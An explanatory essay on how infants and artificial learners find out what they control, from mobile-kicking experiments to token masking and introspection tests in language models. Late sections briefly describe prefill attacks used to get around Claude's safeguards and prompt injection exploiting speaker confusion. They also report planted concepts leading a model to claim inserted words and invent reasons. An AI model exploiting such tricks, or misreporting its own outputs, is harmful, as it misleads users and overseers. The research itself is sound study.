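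Sloan and colleagues describe this change as a phase transition, a sudden reorganisation of the system formed by the baby and the mobile. On this view, agency arises from the interaction across the boundary, not from something inside the baby directing her. Physical systems often fluctuate more just before such a transition. Some babies also fluctuated more, but the boy's fluctuations shrank, which they explain as a decrease in exploration. If the theory is compatible with both patterns, the fluctuations are a weak test of it.

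### What a pause can tell a baby

At first, the boy froze whenever the mobile moved and didn't move again until it stopped. In the first minute, his movements lasted 3.2 seconds on average and his pauses 3.5 seconds. Many of the other babies also alternated between short movements and pauses. In *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?*, Sloan and Kelso (2024) suspect that the babies were, in a sense, running an experiment.

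A simple measure of the baby's influence shows why pauses matter:

ΔP = P(mobile moves | she kicks) − P(mobile moves | she is still)

Suppose a mobile moves 90% of the time when a baby kicks. If it also moves 90% of the time when she is still, her kicking makes no difference. If it moves only 10% of the time when she is still, ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.8. A baby who never stopped kicking could learn how often the mobile moves when she kicks, but not how often it moves when she is still. Pierce and Kuipers avoided this problem in their robot program by building in the assumption that nothing changes when its outputs are zero.

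Freezing also makes the order of events clearer. If the mobile's movement made a baby kick, the two would be correlated even if she had no control over the mobile. Because she stays still until the mobile stops, she can see that its next movement follows her kick. She need not freeze on purpose, since an automatic reaction to something new would produce the same evidence.

Waiting can also be the best way for a baby to find out whether something is responding to it. Watson, Nicholas Butko and Javier Movellan modeled a baby that acts so as to learn as much as possible about this. The model accounted for how babies behaved with a simple robot that reacted to their sounds. The researchers doubted, however, that a brain could carry out the full calculation, and thought babies more likely use a simpler approximation.

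### What more kicking proves

In 2018, the psychologist Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and her colleagues tested whether increased kicking shows that a baby understands she is making the mobile move. They simulated a "babybot" with four limbs. It could raise or lower each limb between three positions, or keep it still. It tended to repeat any movement that had made the mobile move, but it could not predict the effects of its movements or represent one event as the cause of another.

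The babybot still came to move its connected limb more than the others, much as real babies do. Like the can-collecting robot, a baby could repeat movements that have brought good results without representing those results as her own doing.

The babybot did not reproduce the extinction burst, a brief further increase in movement that researchers sometimes see after they disconnect the mobile. Zaadnoordijk and her colleagues argued that the burst is better evidence of a causal model, because a baby who expects the mobile to move might try harder when it doesn't.

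This makes one of Sloan and colleagues' results less decisive. Their babies moved the connected foot about 10.1 metres a minute when they were most active, and 10.3 after the researchers removed the ribbon. Sloan and colleagues conclude that the babies expected a response and were trying to get it back. But the movement stayed high without rising significantly, and a learner driven by past rewards would also keep moving for a while before giving up.

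Two years after the babybot, Zaadnoordijk's group looked for the burst and for a sign of surprise in the brain. They tested 65 babies aged 3 to 4.5 months in the laboratory, and *From Movement to Action*, by Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius, describes the study. When a bracelet on one wrist detected movement, a picture of a mobile wiggled and played a sound. After three and a half minutes, the picture stopped responding. The researchers expected a mismatch negativity, a dip in the brain's electrical activity that follows an unexpected event.

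As a group, the babies moved more while the picture responded, but they showed neither a burst nor a mismatch negativity when it stopped. The researchers then divided the 22 babies with usable brain recordings by whether their brain response was negative or positive. Those with a negative response had a stronger burst in the arm that had controlled the picture. Both groups had shown similar increases in overall movement while the picture responded, which supports the babybot argument that this increase is weak evidence of what a baby understands.

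Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius conclude that only some babies of this age have a model of what their actions do. The babies were divided because the brain's response to unexpected sounds changes from a positive wave to a negative one between two and six months. This complicates the conclusion, because a baby with a positive wave might also have been surprised but had a less mature brain response.

### When the burst doesn't come

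A baby that shows no burst may still have expectations. Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues built a simulated baby that predicts the mobile's response. It chooses among ten levels of activity for each limb, and each level has an interest score. If the mobile's response differs enough from the prediction, the score for that level jumps to 1. If the prediction is accurate, the score drops by 0.1. Training then makes the simulated baby favour the levels with the highest scores, without any reward for moving the mobile.

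The simulated baby moved its connected limb more than the others, but this difference took over a minute to appear, longer than in real babies. After disconnection, the average of 20 runs showed a burst if the mobile had moved in proportion to the limb, but not if it had responded in an all-or-nothing way. Individual runs varied in both conditions.

A third approach, by Scott Kelso and Armin Fuchs, explains the increase in kicking through the physical coupling between limb and mobile, without appealing to rewards or predictions.

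| Model | What drives the movement | More movement while connected | Burst after disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babybot | Repeating movements that had an effect | Yes | No |
| Kelso and Fuchs | Coupling between limb and mobile | Yes | Unclear |
| Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues | Trying movements with surprising effects | Yes | Sometimes |

Even a reliable burst would not prove that infants have a sense of agency, because the last model predicts what the mobile will do without representing who made it move.

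Evidence from older babies is mixed as well. In *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026) gave 30 babies aged five to six months a toy monkey that repeated the sounds they made. The babies vocalised more and more over three minutes. When an experimenter switched the monkey off, their vocalising rose and then fell on average, but the pattern was not statistically significant. In an earlier study, where a toy responded in a different way, seven-month-olds did vocalise more once the response stopped.

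Diprossimo and colleagues excluded another 24 babies because they became too upset to continue. Excluding them might have hidden some of the effect, since a baby who notices that she has lost control may cry instead of trying again. In a 1985 experiment, two-month-olds smiled when pulling a cord turned on a music box, and tended to become angry when someone secretly disconnected the cord.

When agency begins also depends on what the word means. In *What senses of agency can infants have?*, Zaadnoordijk, Hunnius and colleagues describe the sense of agency as a feeling that researchers can't assume infants have. A burst of movement can be evidence that a baby predicts the effects of her actions, but she can't report whether producing those effects feels like anything.

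### The spot of rouge

Children pass the best-known test of self-recognition much later. An experimenter secretly puts a spot of rouge on a child's face and lets her look in a mirror. By the middle of the second year, many children touch their own face when they see the reflection. Around the same age, they begin to look embarrassed in front of a mirror, which Rochat and Striano take as a sign that they are starting to imagine how other people see them.

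A mirror image moves exactly as the child does, and five-month-olds can already detect that kind of match. Babies of that age or older who fail the mirror test must therefore fail for some other reason. To pass, a child has to understand that the face in the mirror is her own, and so that the spot is on her. A baby can know how to shake a rattle before she understands this, so the test reveals little about when she learned what she controls.

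### What infants don't have to find out

Part of the agent–environment boundary is built into a baby's anatomy. Commands to the muscles leave the spinal cord along motor nerves, and sensory signals arrive along sensory nerves. A baby therefore doesn't have to sort one unlabelled stream of signals into things she did and things she sensed.

She also starts with a rough map of her body. According to *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots*, genes help set up brain areas that represent neighbouring parts of the body next to each other, and experience refines these maps before and after birth. A fetus begins to move spontaneously at seven or eight weeks and later touches its own mouth and feet, which are especially sensitive. By the time a full-term baby first sees a mobile, she has had months of practice at linking movements with sensations.

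Like Pierce and Kuipers' program, an infant has to learn what her commands do. She has hundreds of muscles, and activating one can move several parts of her body. Unlike the program, she is also surrounded by people and objects that move by themselves. Proprioception helps because it senses only her own body. But it also senses her arm moving when someone else moves it, so she needs something like an efference copy to tell that she didn't move it herself.

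An artificial learner can have the same advantages as an infant if its designer labels its outputs and gives it sensors for its own body. A program that receives its own outputs and everyone else's in one unlabelled sequence has no such labels or sensors. It could still look for effects that depend on what it does, as a baby does with the mobile, but it would first have to work out which items in the sequence it had produced.

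## How artificial learners can find out what they control

In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken tries to cross a busy road. At each step, a program playing the game chooses to move forwards, move backwards or do nothing, records its choice, and receives the new screen as a grid of coloured dots. Nothing on the screen marks the chicken as the program's own, but the program can find this out because the chicken's movement depends on the program's choices and the cars' movement doesn't. Researchers have built several methods on this difference, and they fail in different situations.

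### Guessing the button from the screen

An inverse model works backwards from effects to actions. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained one together with a second network that summarises each screen:

1. An encoder turns two successive screens into two short lists of numbers, called features.
2. The inverse model takes both lists and guesses which action came between them.
3. Training adjusts both networks so that the guesses improve.

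In Freeway, the encoder would learn to keep the chicken's position, because a change in it shows which button the program pressed. If the program presses buttons at random, training does not push the encoder to keep the cars' positions, because the buttons don't affect the cars. The resulting features mostly describe what the program can influence.

Pathak and colleagues wanted such features for a curiosity-driven program, which they rewarded for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict. The program might watch leaves blowing in the wind forever if it had to predict every pixel, because it would never learn to predict their movement. Predicting only the features keeps the leaves from affecting its reward.

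In 2012, Marc Bellemare, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling used Atari games to study the part of the screen that a player's action affects, which they called the contingent region. In a simulator, one can find this region by copying the game's state, trying each button from that state and marking the pixels that differ. In 2019, Jongwook Choi and colleagues instead trained an inverse model with an attention mechanism, which gives some parts of the screen more weight than others. The parts that help most in guessing the action tend to contain the player's character.

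Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, object that inverse models learn associations, which need not be effects. If the Freeway program has learned to press "forwards" whenever there is a gap in the traffic, the inverse model can predict the button from the gap before the chicken has moved. Training can then favor an encoder that keeps information about the cars, even though the program doesn't control them.

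An inverse model can also miss things that the program controls. If a button lights a lamp and opens a door, the lamp is enough to identify the button, and the encoder can ignore the door. A television with a remote control causes a different problem for a curious program. If each press brings up a random channel, the change of picture reveals the press, so the encoder may keep the picture. The program can never predict the next channel, so it may go on pressing for the reward.

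### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

An animal or robot senses only a mixture of reafference and exafference, so Wilkins and Stathis asked how a forward model could learn to predict the reafference alone. Engineers sometimes try to remove outside influences during training. Schröder-Schetelig and colleagues (2010), for example, trained a two-legged robot's forward model on flat ground, and the robot then used the model's errors to keep its balance on slopes. But gravity acted on the robot throughout training, so the model learned gravity's pull as part of the effects of the robot's own movements. Wilkins and Stathis point out that the robot would therefore fail to steady itself on Mars, where gravity is weaker.

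Their own method requires the learner to do nothing from time to time. Write ∅ for doing nothing, x for the current observation and X′(a) for the next observation if the agent takes action a. The reafference is the difference between two expected observations:

δ(a | x) = E[X′(a) | x] − E[X′(∅) | x]

Wilkins and Stathis train a network f to predict the total change in the observation from the current observation x and the action a. The network's prediction for doing nothing, f(x, ∅), is the exafference, and the difference f(x, a) − f(x, ∅) is the reafference. The network is trained like an ordinary forward model, and only the subtraction separates the two parts. The baby under the mobile needs the same comparison to learn which of the mobile's movements it causes.

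They tested this on a simulated agent that stands on a turning platform and can also turn by itself. If the agent turns 5 degrees to the left while the platform carries it 5 degrees to the right, the total change is zero and its view stays the same. If it had done nothing, it would have ended up 5 degrees to the right, so its own contribution must be 5 degrees to the left. The network recovered both turns even when they cancelled out, helped by the platform's colour, which showed which way the platform was about to turn.

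In Freeway, the method separated the chicken's movement from the cars'. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, it attributed the pull of gravity to the environment, which the walking robot's model had failed to do.

The effect of an action usually depends on the situation, so the method estimates the effect separately for each observation. If a robot tries to step into a square that is free 70% of the time, it moves 0.7 squares on average, but it never actually moves that distance in one step. The effect is one square when the square is free and zero when it is blocked.

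The designer has to choose which action counts as doing nothing. Corcoll and Vicente argued in 2020 that doing nothing has effects too. Wilkins and Stathis reply that such effects belong to the environment by definition. This is consistent but can give odd results. Suppose doing nothing means that the motors have no power. When a robot holds a cup in the air, the method counts the cup staying up as the robot's effect, since the cup would fall without power. If the robot then cuts the power and drops the cup, the method records no effect.

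The method also measures an action's effects only one step ahead. When the agent pushes the cart and the cart keeps rolling, the rolling counts as exafference from the next step onwards. Wilkins and Stathis suggest following each action with several steps of doing nothing and comparing the results over the whole sequence, but leave this to later work.

In one respect their method is more thorough than the human brain. When people nudge an eyeball, the room appears to jump, and the brain doesn't cancel the jump. Subtraction would count it as reafference, because the method counts changes caused by any of the agent's movements.

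### How much an agent could influence

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent could have, whichever action it actually takes. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, using the mathematics of communication channels. They treat the agent as a sender, its actions as the message and its later observations as what arrives:

empowerment = max over p(a) of Σₐ p(a) Σₒ p(o | a) log₂ [p(o | a) / p(o)]

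The two sums give the mutual information between actions and observations, the number of bits that an observation carries about the action before it. Here p(o) is the overall probability of the observation when the agent picks its actions according to p(a). The maximum is over all choices of p(a).

Suppose an agent has a red button and a green one, and a lamp lights up in the colour of the pressed button 90% of the time and in the other colour 10% of the time. The agent sends the most information when it presses each button half the time. Someone who hasn't seen which button was pressed is then one bit uncertain about the lamp's colour. Someone who has seen it is still 0.47 bits uncertain, because the lamp sometimes lights up in the other colour. The agent's empowerment is the difference, 0.53 bits.

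| Chance that the lamp matches the button | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |

A lamp that usually shows the wrong colour gives the agent as much influence as one that usually shows the right colour, since the agent can press the other button.

Empowerment is a maximum over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so it doesn't depend on how the agent actually chooses them. If the agent presses red 90% of the time, the lamp gives only 0.21 bits of information about which button was pressed, and if it always presses red, the lamp gives none. Its empowerment is still 0.53 bits in both cases, because the buttons affect the lamp in the same way as before.

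An agent can't tell from its empowerment which events it caused. When the lamp turns red, the agent may have caused this, or the agent may have pressed green and the lamp malfunctioned. Empowerment also doesn't measure how much the outcomes matter. Two buttons that control a floodgate provide no more bits of empowerment than two that control a lamp, so an agent that seeks empowerment may collect trivial options.

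The calculation also requires the probabilities p(o | a), which a learner has to estimate first. To plan ahead, it has to consider whole sequences of actions, and even two buttons allow 1,024 sequences of ten presses.

### A reward for making a difference

Xu and Triesch (2025), in *From Kicking to Causality*, use the size of an effect as a reward. They simulated a baby lying under a mobile, as in the experiments with real infants. The simulated baby sees through one eye, senses the angles of its joints and decides every 0.6 seconds whether to move each of 12 joints in its arms and legs. Because later rewards are heavily discounted, it chooses movements almost entirely for their immediate reward.

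Their reward for an action a, which they call the Causal Action Influence Score, is

C(a) = W(p(h | a), p(h))

Here h is a summary of what the baby sees next. The distribution p(h | a) describes what it sees after action a, and p(h) is the same thing averaged over its actions. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves.

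If a kick shifts the mobile by 10 centimetres and the baby kicks half the time, the mobile is always in the shifted position after a kick, but only half the time overall. Turning the overall distribution of positions into the distribution after a kick means moving half the probability by 10 centimetres, so the reward for kicking is 5 centimetres. If kicking has no effect and the baby kicks at random, the two distributions are the same and the reward is zero.

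Each simulation lasted 2,500 steps, or about 25 minutes of simulated time. The mobile hung free for the first 500 steps. Xu and Triesch then tied it to one of the baby's limbs for 1,500 steps and untied it for the last 500. In a harder version, they also shook the mobile throughout with a 40-newton force in random directions.

Xu and Triesch compared their score with simpler rewards, including how far the mobile moved and how much the baby's view changed. When the mobile was otherwise still, the new score and both of these rewards taught the baby to move the tied limb. When they shook the mobile, the simpler rewards were high and erratic in all three phases, and only the new score still taught it to do so. When Xu and Triesch added a reward for surprise, meaning the error in the baby's predictions, the baby also showed an extinction burst after they untied the limb.

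The score pushes the baby towards a mixture of kicking and resting, because the reward for each is proportional to how often the baby does the other. If the baby kicks 90% of the time, the mobile is in the shifted position 90% of the time anyway, so a kick earns only 1 centimetre, while lying still earns 9. The score could still increase kicking in Xu and Triesch's simulation, because they had built in a slight reluctance to move. With their settings, a baby that had learned nothing would move each joint about a third of the time.

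### Noise and hidden causes

The random force that Xu and Triesch call a confounder was noise, because it was independent of what the baby did, and a confounder influences both the action and the outcome. They conclude that a robust learner has to infer causes instead of detecting correlations, but p(h | a) is itself a statistical association. It can differ from p(h | do(a)) if a hidden cause of h also drives the baby's choice.

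Their score can fail when there is such a cause. Imagine that nothing connects the baby to the mobile, but a fan blows the mobile 10 centimetres to one side whenever the light is on. The light is on half the time, and the baby kicks 90% of the time in the light and 10% of the time in the dark.

| | Chance that the mobile is displaced |
|---|---|
| Overall | 50% |
| After a kick | 90% |
| After a kick in the light | 100% |
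| After resting in the light | 100% |

The score compares the first two rows and gives kicking a reward of 4 centimetres, even though kicking has no effect. The last two rows show that kicking makes no difference once the light is taken into account.

The formula in *From Kicking to Causality* conditions on the action alone, but the simulated baby chooses its actions partly from what it sees and feels, so its experience could mislead it about what it causes. If it tends to kick when the mobile is already swinging, its kicks will often come before movement they didn't cause. The baby also chooses partly at random, which weakens the link between what it senses and what it does but doesn't remove it.

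The simpler rewards may also have failed because of noise, a less fundamental reason than the one Xu and Triesch suggest. Shaking adds a large and variable amount of movement after both kicks and rests. If kicking still adds a little on average, a learner could detect the difference by averaging over enough trials. The experiment shows that the new score works better under noise in the time available, but it doesn't test whether the score distinguishes causes from correlations.

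Wilkins and Stathis deal with part of this problem by comparing actions under the same observation. They have to assume that the agent bases its choice only on that observation. They concede that this may be unrealistic for animals, whose actions take time and may depend on bodily states the animals don't sense. The comparison can also go wrong if it leaves out something the agent saw earlier and is acting on.

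A more direct remedy is to choose some actions at random, so that nothing in the world determines them. A baby that kicked at random would soon find that its kicks don't affect the fan. But random actions are risky for a machine that can damage itself or others, and the learner must still take enough of them in each kind of situation to learn what it controls there.

### Finding oneself on the screen

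People can often tell within seconds which figure in an unfamiliar game is theirs. In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), Julian De Freitas and colleagues gave 124 people simple video games with several figures, any of which might be the one they controlled. People had to identify their figure to play well, and they did so almost as efficiently as possible. Well-known deep reinforcement-learning algorithms did far worse, even though they can master much more complex games.

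A simplified case shows how little evidence an ideal player needs to identify the figure she controls. Suppose one of four figures obeys the arrow keys, and the other three each move in one of four directions at random. When the player presses "left", her figure moves left, and each of the others has a 1/4 chance of doing the same.

| Presses | Chance that only her figure has obeyed every time |
|---|---|
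| 1 | (3/4)³ ≈ 42% |
| 2 | (15/16)³ ≈ 82% |
| 3 | (63/64)³ ≈ 95% |

Three presses are usually enough if she remembers which figures have already failed to move as directed. It also helps to make these presses before heading for the goal, because she doesn't know where she is starting from until she has made them.

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that this ability lets people adapt flexibly to new settings. One likely reason the algorithms struggle is that a standard algorithm learns which button tends to earn reward for a given screen, averaged over many games. If the player's figure changes from game to game, the same screen requires "left" in one game and "right" in another. The program then has to gather new evidence in each game and remember it from one press to the next. With a memory, it could learn to do this, but the reward doesn't show what the program is missing.

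A language model can try to work out what it controls by reasoning in words. *Reason to Play* (2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek V3.2 played a version of Zelda. Its instructions listed six commands, such as "up" and "wait", but didn't explain the game. Before its first move, the model produced more than 12,000 characters of reasoning, mostly about which of the coloured objects it controlled. It considered whether it might be the green object or the dark blue one, and worked out which moves each could make. Then it chose "up" and identified its own object from the result.

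This game differed from those of De Freitas and colleagues, and a single run can't show how reliably the model identifies the figure it controls. A single move also can't rule out coincidence, as the first row of the table shows. Still, the model recognized without practice that it had to identify its figure before it could plan. This may be because its training text presumably includes many descriptions of games in which a player controls one figure. An algorithm that starts from nothing has to discover that it controls a figure, as well as which one.

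### Two very small networks

In June 2026, two researchers each posted a preprint on how a much simpler learner might separate its own effects from the rest of the world. Both worked alone, and neither preprint had been through peer review. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, used a network with fewer than 100,000 adjustable numbers. It received four wave-like signals and could change one of them by adding twice its own action. Ye gave it two predictors, only one of which received the action as an input, and defined

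agency gain = squared error without the action − squared error with it

If the action adds either 2 or −2 at random, the best guess for a predictor that doesn't receive the action is the midpoint, which gives a squared error of 4. A predictor that receives the action has an error of only 0.0025, from the signal's noise, so the gain is almost 4. If the action always adds 2, both predictors learn to predict it and the gain is zero. Agency gain therefore detects only actions that vary, much as the lamp carries no information about an agent that always presses red.

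When Ye trained the network to increase its agency gain directly, the action froze at a nearly constant value and the gain disappeared. The network did better when it compared four candidate actions at each step and took the one for which its two predictors' predictions differed most. Its actions then kept varying, and knowing the action reduced the prediction error by an average of 84% over five runs.

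A predictor might receive the action as input without using it. To test for this, Ye replaced that input with zero while the action continued to change the signal. If the predictor relies on the action, its error should rise sharply.

| Network | Error reduction from knowing the action | Error after disconnection, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| After training on random actions | 98.8% | 0.95 times |
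| After learning to choose varied actions | 80.7% | 17 times |
| With a frozen action | 0.4% | 141 times |

The test gave a misleading result in two of these three cases, as Ye acknowledges. The predictor trained on random actions did use the action, but the network's own untrained choices during the test were close to zero, so replacing them with zero changed almost nothing. The predictor trained with the frozen action had come to rely on one constant number, so its error rose sharply when that number was replaced with zero. A large increase in error shows that the predictor uses its input, but not that the input adds any information.

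Ye also looked for a record of past actions inside the network. Even after Ye trained the network to mark the 50 steps following a burst of activity, a simple readout recognised only 12.3% of them. The figure rose to 56.5% when Ye gave the network an extra input, a slowly fading trace of how strongly it had acted. The improvement is less surprising than Ye suggests, because the trace itself nearly identifies those steps. However, the low figure without the trace shows that a learner can allow for its actions in its predictions without keeping a readable record of them. Similarly, people can steer a crooked line straight without noticing that their hand has strayed.

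Most of these results come from a single run on artificial signals. The network also failed to detect when another agent had acted, and Ye's attempts to extend the method to two-dimensional movement didn't work.

Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, tested whether detecting its own effects changes an agent's long-term behaviour. Han built Ye's two predictors into a small agent that had to learn to avoid a harmful action. Only one of two versions of the agent could use what it had detected to make slow, lasting changes to its behaviour. The two versions had almost identical agency gains (0.828 and 0.825), and both avoided the harm while they could consult a memory of past episodes. After Han erased that memory, the version with slow learning still avoided the harmful action every time, while the other never did.

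Detection alone was therefore not enough. But the design made this result almost inevitable, because the version without slow learning had nowhere else to store what it had learned. In a harder task with 24-number observations, the version with slow learning succeeded 74% of the time, and the version without it again failed every time.

Han's rule for slow learning multiplies three scores between 0 and 1, for whether an event belongs to the agent, whether the agent caused it and whether it matters. An event that the agent didn't cause scores zero, however important it is. If the rule averaged the scores instead, the same event could score 2/3. In a simulation where most events failed one of the three conditions, the agent came to prefer the wrong action under averaging and the right one under multiplication.

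### What the designer still supplies

Every one of these learners receives its actions already separated from everything else.

| Method | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|
| Inverse model | The action taken, as the correct answer to each guess |
| Do-nothing subtraction | The action taken, and which action counts as doing nothing |
| Empowerment | The list of possible actions |
| Xu and Triesch's score | The choice made for each joint |
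| Ye's agency gain | The action, as an input to one of the two predictors |
| Han's slow learning | The action, and a tag for whose action it was |
| DeepSeek V3.2 in the Zelda game | The list of commands |

A wiring mistake could make these methods identify the wrong arm as the learner's own. If two robots worked side by side and the second robot's commands reached the first robot's learning program under the label "my action", an inverse model would learn to infer those commands from the movements of the second robot's arm. Do-nothing subtraction would classify those movements as reafference, and the agency gain would be high. The program would treat the first robot's own arm as one more object that moves by itself.

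These methods find the effects of whichever signal is labeled as the program's own actions, so they can't check whether the label is correct. To detect a wrong label, the program would need a separate record of the commands it sent, which it could compare with the commands it receives as its own.

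## Language models and the text they wrote

A language model has no separate channel for its own actions, whereas a baby's commands and sensations travel along different nerves. The model receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), in which the user's question, the model's earlier replies and the results of its searches all have the same form. The network turns this sequence into a probability for each possible next token. Other software then picks one and appends it to the sequence, and the network processes it like any other token.

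Developers of language models add the split between agent and environment themselves. They put markers in the text to show where each piece came from, and when they train the model by reinforcement learning, they reinforce only the tokens it generated.

### Markers in the text

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to answer questions with the help of a search engine. Their loop works as follows:

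1. The model writes out its reasoning and then a search query, with a marker before and after the query.
2. When the closing marker appears, the software pauses the model and runs the search.
3. The software puts the retrieved passages between two other markers and appends them to the sequence.
4. The model carries on from there, and either searches again or writes an answer between a third pair of markers.

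If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software appends "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." The model then continues from a first-person statement that it didn't write.

The markers are tokens too, so they separate the speakers only if the model has learned to rely on them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that when a text's style suggests a different speaker from its marker, the model's internal representation of who is speaking mostly follows the style.

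### Training on the model's own words

In a Markov decision process, the agent and the environment supply alternate factors in the probability of a run. Taking logarithms turns this product into two sums, where hₜ is the history before action aₜ:

log P(run) = Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ) + Σ log p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Training changes the agent's weights. The second sum doesn't depend on them, so it normally drops out of the calculation. But a language model also assigns a probability to every word the search engine returns. A program that treats the whole sequence as the model's output will train the model on both sums.

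Jin and colleagues prevent this with a mask, I(yₜ), which is 1 if the model generated token yₜ and 0 if the token came from a retrieved passage. Leaving out the terms that limit the size of each step, the update is proportional to

Σₜ I(yₜ) · Aₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the token more likely, and Aₜ, the advantage, is positive if things turned out better than expected and negative if worse. Suppose the model looks up a river's length, retrieves an encyclopedia entry and answers correctly. Without the mask, training would make the model more likely to write the encyclopedia entry. After a wrong answer, training would make the same entry less likely, even though nothing was wrong with it.

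To test the mask, Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with and without it. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the model answered 43.1% exactly right with the mask and 34.3% without it. The mask helped on all seven sets, by 6 to 13 percentage points. Even the unmasked version did better than a model trained to reason without searching, which averaged 27.6%. But the comparison covers only one model and one training algorithm, and the choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the mask. With the mask and a different algorithm, the same model averaged 35.0%.

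The mask depends on who produced the tokens, not on what they mean. *R-Search* (2025) describes a similar system, in which training ignores a retrieved passage but includes the model's own restatement of the passage's evidence.

Later training systems have kept the mask and tried to make it more exact. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, tells engineers to build the mask piece by piece while the model is acting and never to reconstruct it afterwards. Reconstruction is unreliable because much of the software around a model handles text instead of tokens, and *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) points out that converting tokens to text and back may not return the same tokens. For example, a model might write "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", and the training program might then read it as a single token that the model never produced. *Miles v0.1* (2026) avoids this by having one server keep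 track of the original tokens throughout.

Some systems also exclude from training some tokens that the model did generate. The program that runs the model and the program that trains it can calculate different probabilities for the same token. *Let It Flow* (2025) leaves a token out of training if its probability is too much higher in the training program than in the program that runs the model.

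### Learning to predict the environment

The mask stops training from reinforcing the environment's tokens, but it also stops the model from learning to predict them. *ECHO* (2026) uses the reward to reinforce only the model's own tokens, and separately trains it as a forward model, to predict the tokens that the environment returned.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested whether training on such predictions before reinforcement learning helps. Using 50,000 records of another model typing commands into a computer terminal, they trained some models to imitate only the commands and others to predict the terminal's output as well. All the models then went through the same reinforcement learning, with the terminal's output masked as usual. The table shows how many of 89 new terminal tasks they solved.

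| Model size and attempts | Trained on commands only | Trained on commands and output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, one attempt | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| 4 billion parameters, 16 attempts | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| 8 billion parameters, one attempt | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| 8 billion parameters, 16 attempts | 23.6% | 27.0% |

The larger model became slightly less likely to solve a task in one attempt but solved more tasks when given several. Zhang and colleagues' margins of error (about half a point for one attempt and 1.3 points for 16) account for variation between attempts but not between training runs, so another training run might give a different pattern. The researchers also found that a model trained only to imitate commands became worse at predicting the terminal's output than it was before this training, which shows that a model can improve at acting while losing some of its knowledge of what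 its actions do.

Predicting everything the environment returns may not be the best remedy. *Model What Matters* (2026) reports that *ECHO*'s method is unstable and sometimes does worse than reinforcement learning alone. Its own method trains the model to predict only the parts of an observation that matter for later decisions.

### Asking a model whether it meant what it said

The mask is used only in training, so afterwards a model has to rely on markers to tell which words are its own. These markers can mislead it. For example, a developer can write the start of the model's reply and have the model continue from there (prefilling). To detect this, the model would need some record of what it had been about to write.

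A model may have such a record. It computes a pattern of internal activity at each token and can draw on these patterns when it processes later tokens. The activity just before a reply contains information about what is likely to come next.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in October 2025) tested whether the company's Claude models use this information. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or it was an accident. The models typically called it an accident.

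Lindsey then repeated the test after planting the concept of bread in the model's activity while it read the sentence. He had found the pattern for bread by recording the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activity for other words. The model now claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

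He used 50 pairs of sentences and inserted words, and several controls:

- Planting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so the concept had to match the inserted word.
- Planting the right concept after the inserted word, during the follow-up question, did not have the effect either.
- He checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the planted concept had simply overwritten it.

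The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and weaker in others.

In a separate experiment, Lindsey told models that he might plant a thought and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected the thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials, before writing anything that could reveal it. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to notice a thought. Lindsey concludes that models have some ability to report on their internal states, but a highly unreliable one.

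### Is this a comparator?

The model seems to compare an event with an earlier prediction and to classify the event as not its own if the two don't match, much as people may use a comparator to tell which movements are their own. Timing matters too, as it did in Wegner and Wheatley's cursor experiment, where a word had its effect only if people heard it shortly before the cursor stopped.

An efference copy exists only in the animal that sent the command, but a language model's activity depends on its weights and the text so far. A second copy of the model that read the same conversation would compute practically the same activity, so it should identify the first copy's words as its own. The check can also fail for a single copy because it tests whether a word was likely, which is usually a good guide to whether the model produced it. The model may fail to recognize a word it generated if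 the software happened to pick an unlikely token, and if a developer inserts exactly what the model would have written, there is no mismatch to detect.

Lindsey himself suggests that a narrow circuit could produce these results without the model having any general awareness of its own states. The circuit would track whether each word was expected, which helps a model predict any text. Claude's developers also train it to resist prefills, because people use them to get around its safeguards.

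An even simpler possibility is that the planted concept changed how the model understood the sentence. If the sentence seemed related to bread, the model could infer that "bread" was a natural reply without using any record of what it had been about to say. The copying control doesn't rule this out, because a model that understood the sentence differently could still copy it word for word.

### Follow-up experiments

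In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) ran a similar test on Llama 3.1, an openly available Meta model, using activity from real questions instead of planted concepts. They paired open questions, such as "Think of a food", with specific ones, such as "Describe haggis". The model had to answer and then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer.

When the researchers began the answer to the open question with "Haggis is", the model usually detected the prefill. When they then replaced its stored activity for the open question with its activity for the haggis question, it stopped reporting the prefill. Across five topics, the probability of reporting a prefill started between 0.56 and 0.99, then fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The same replacement could also make the model wrongly report a prefill when it had freely chosen another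 food, and this happened in all eight topics tested.

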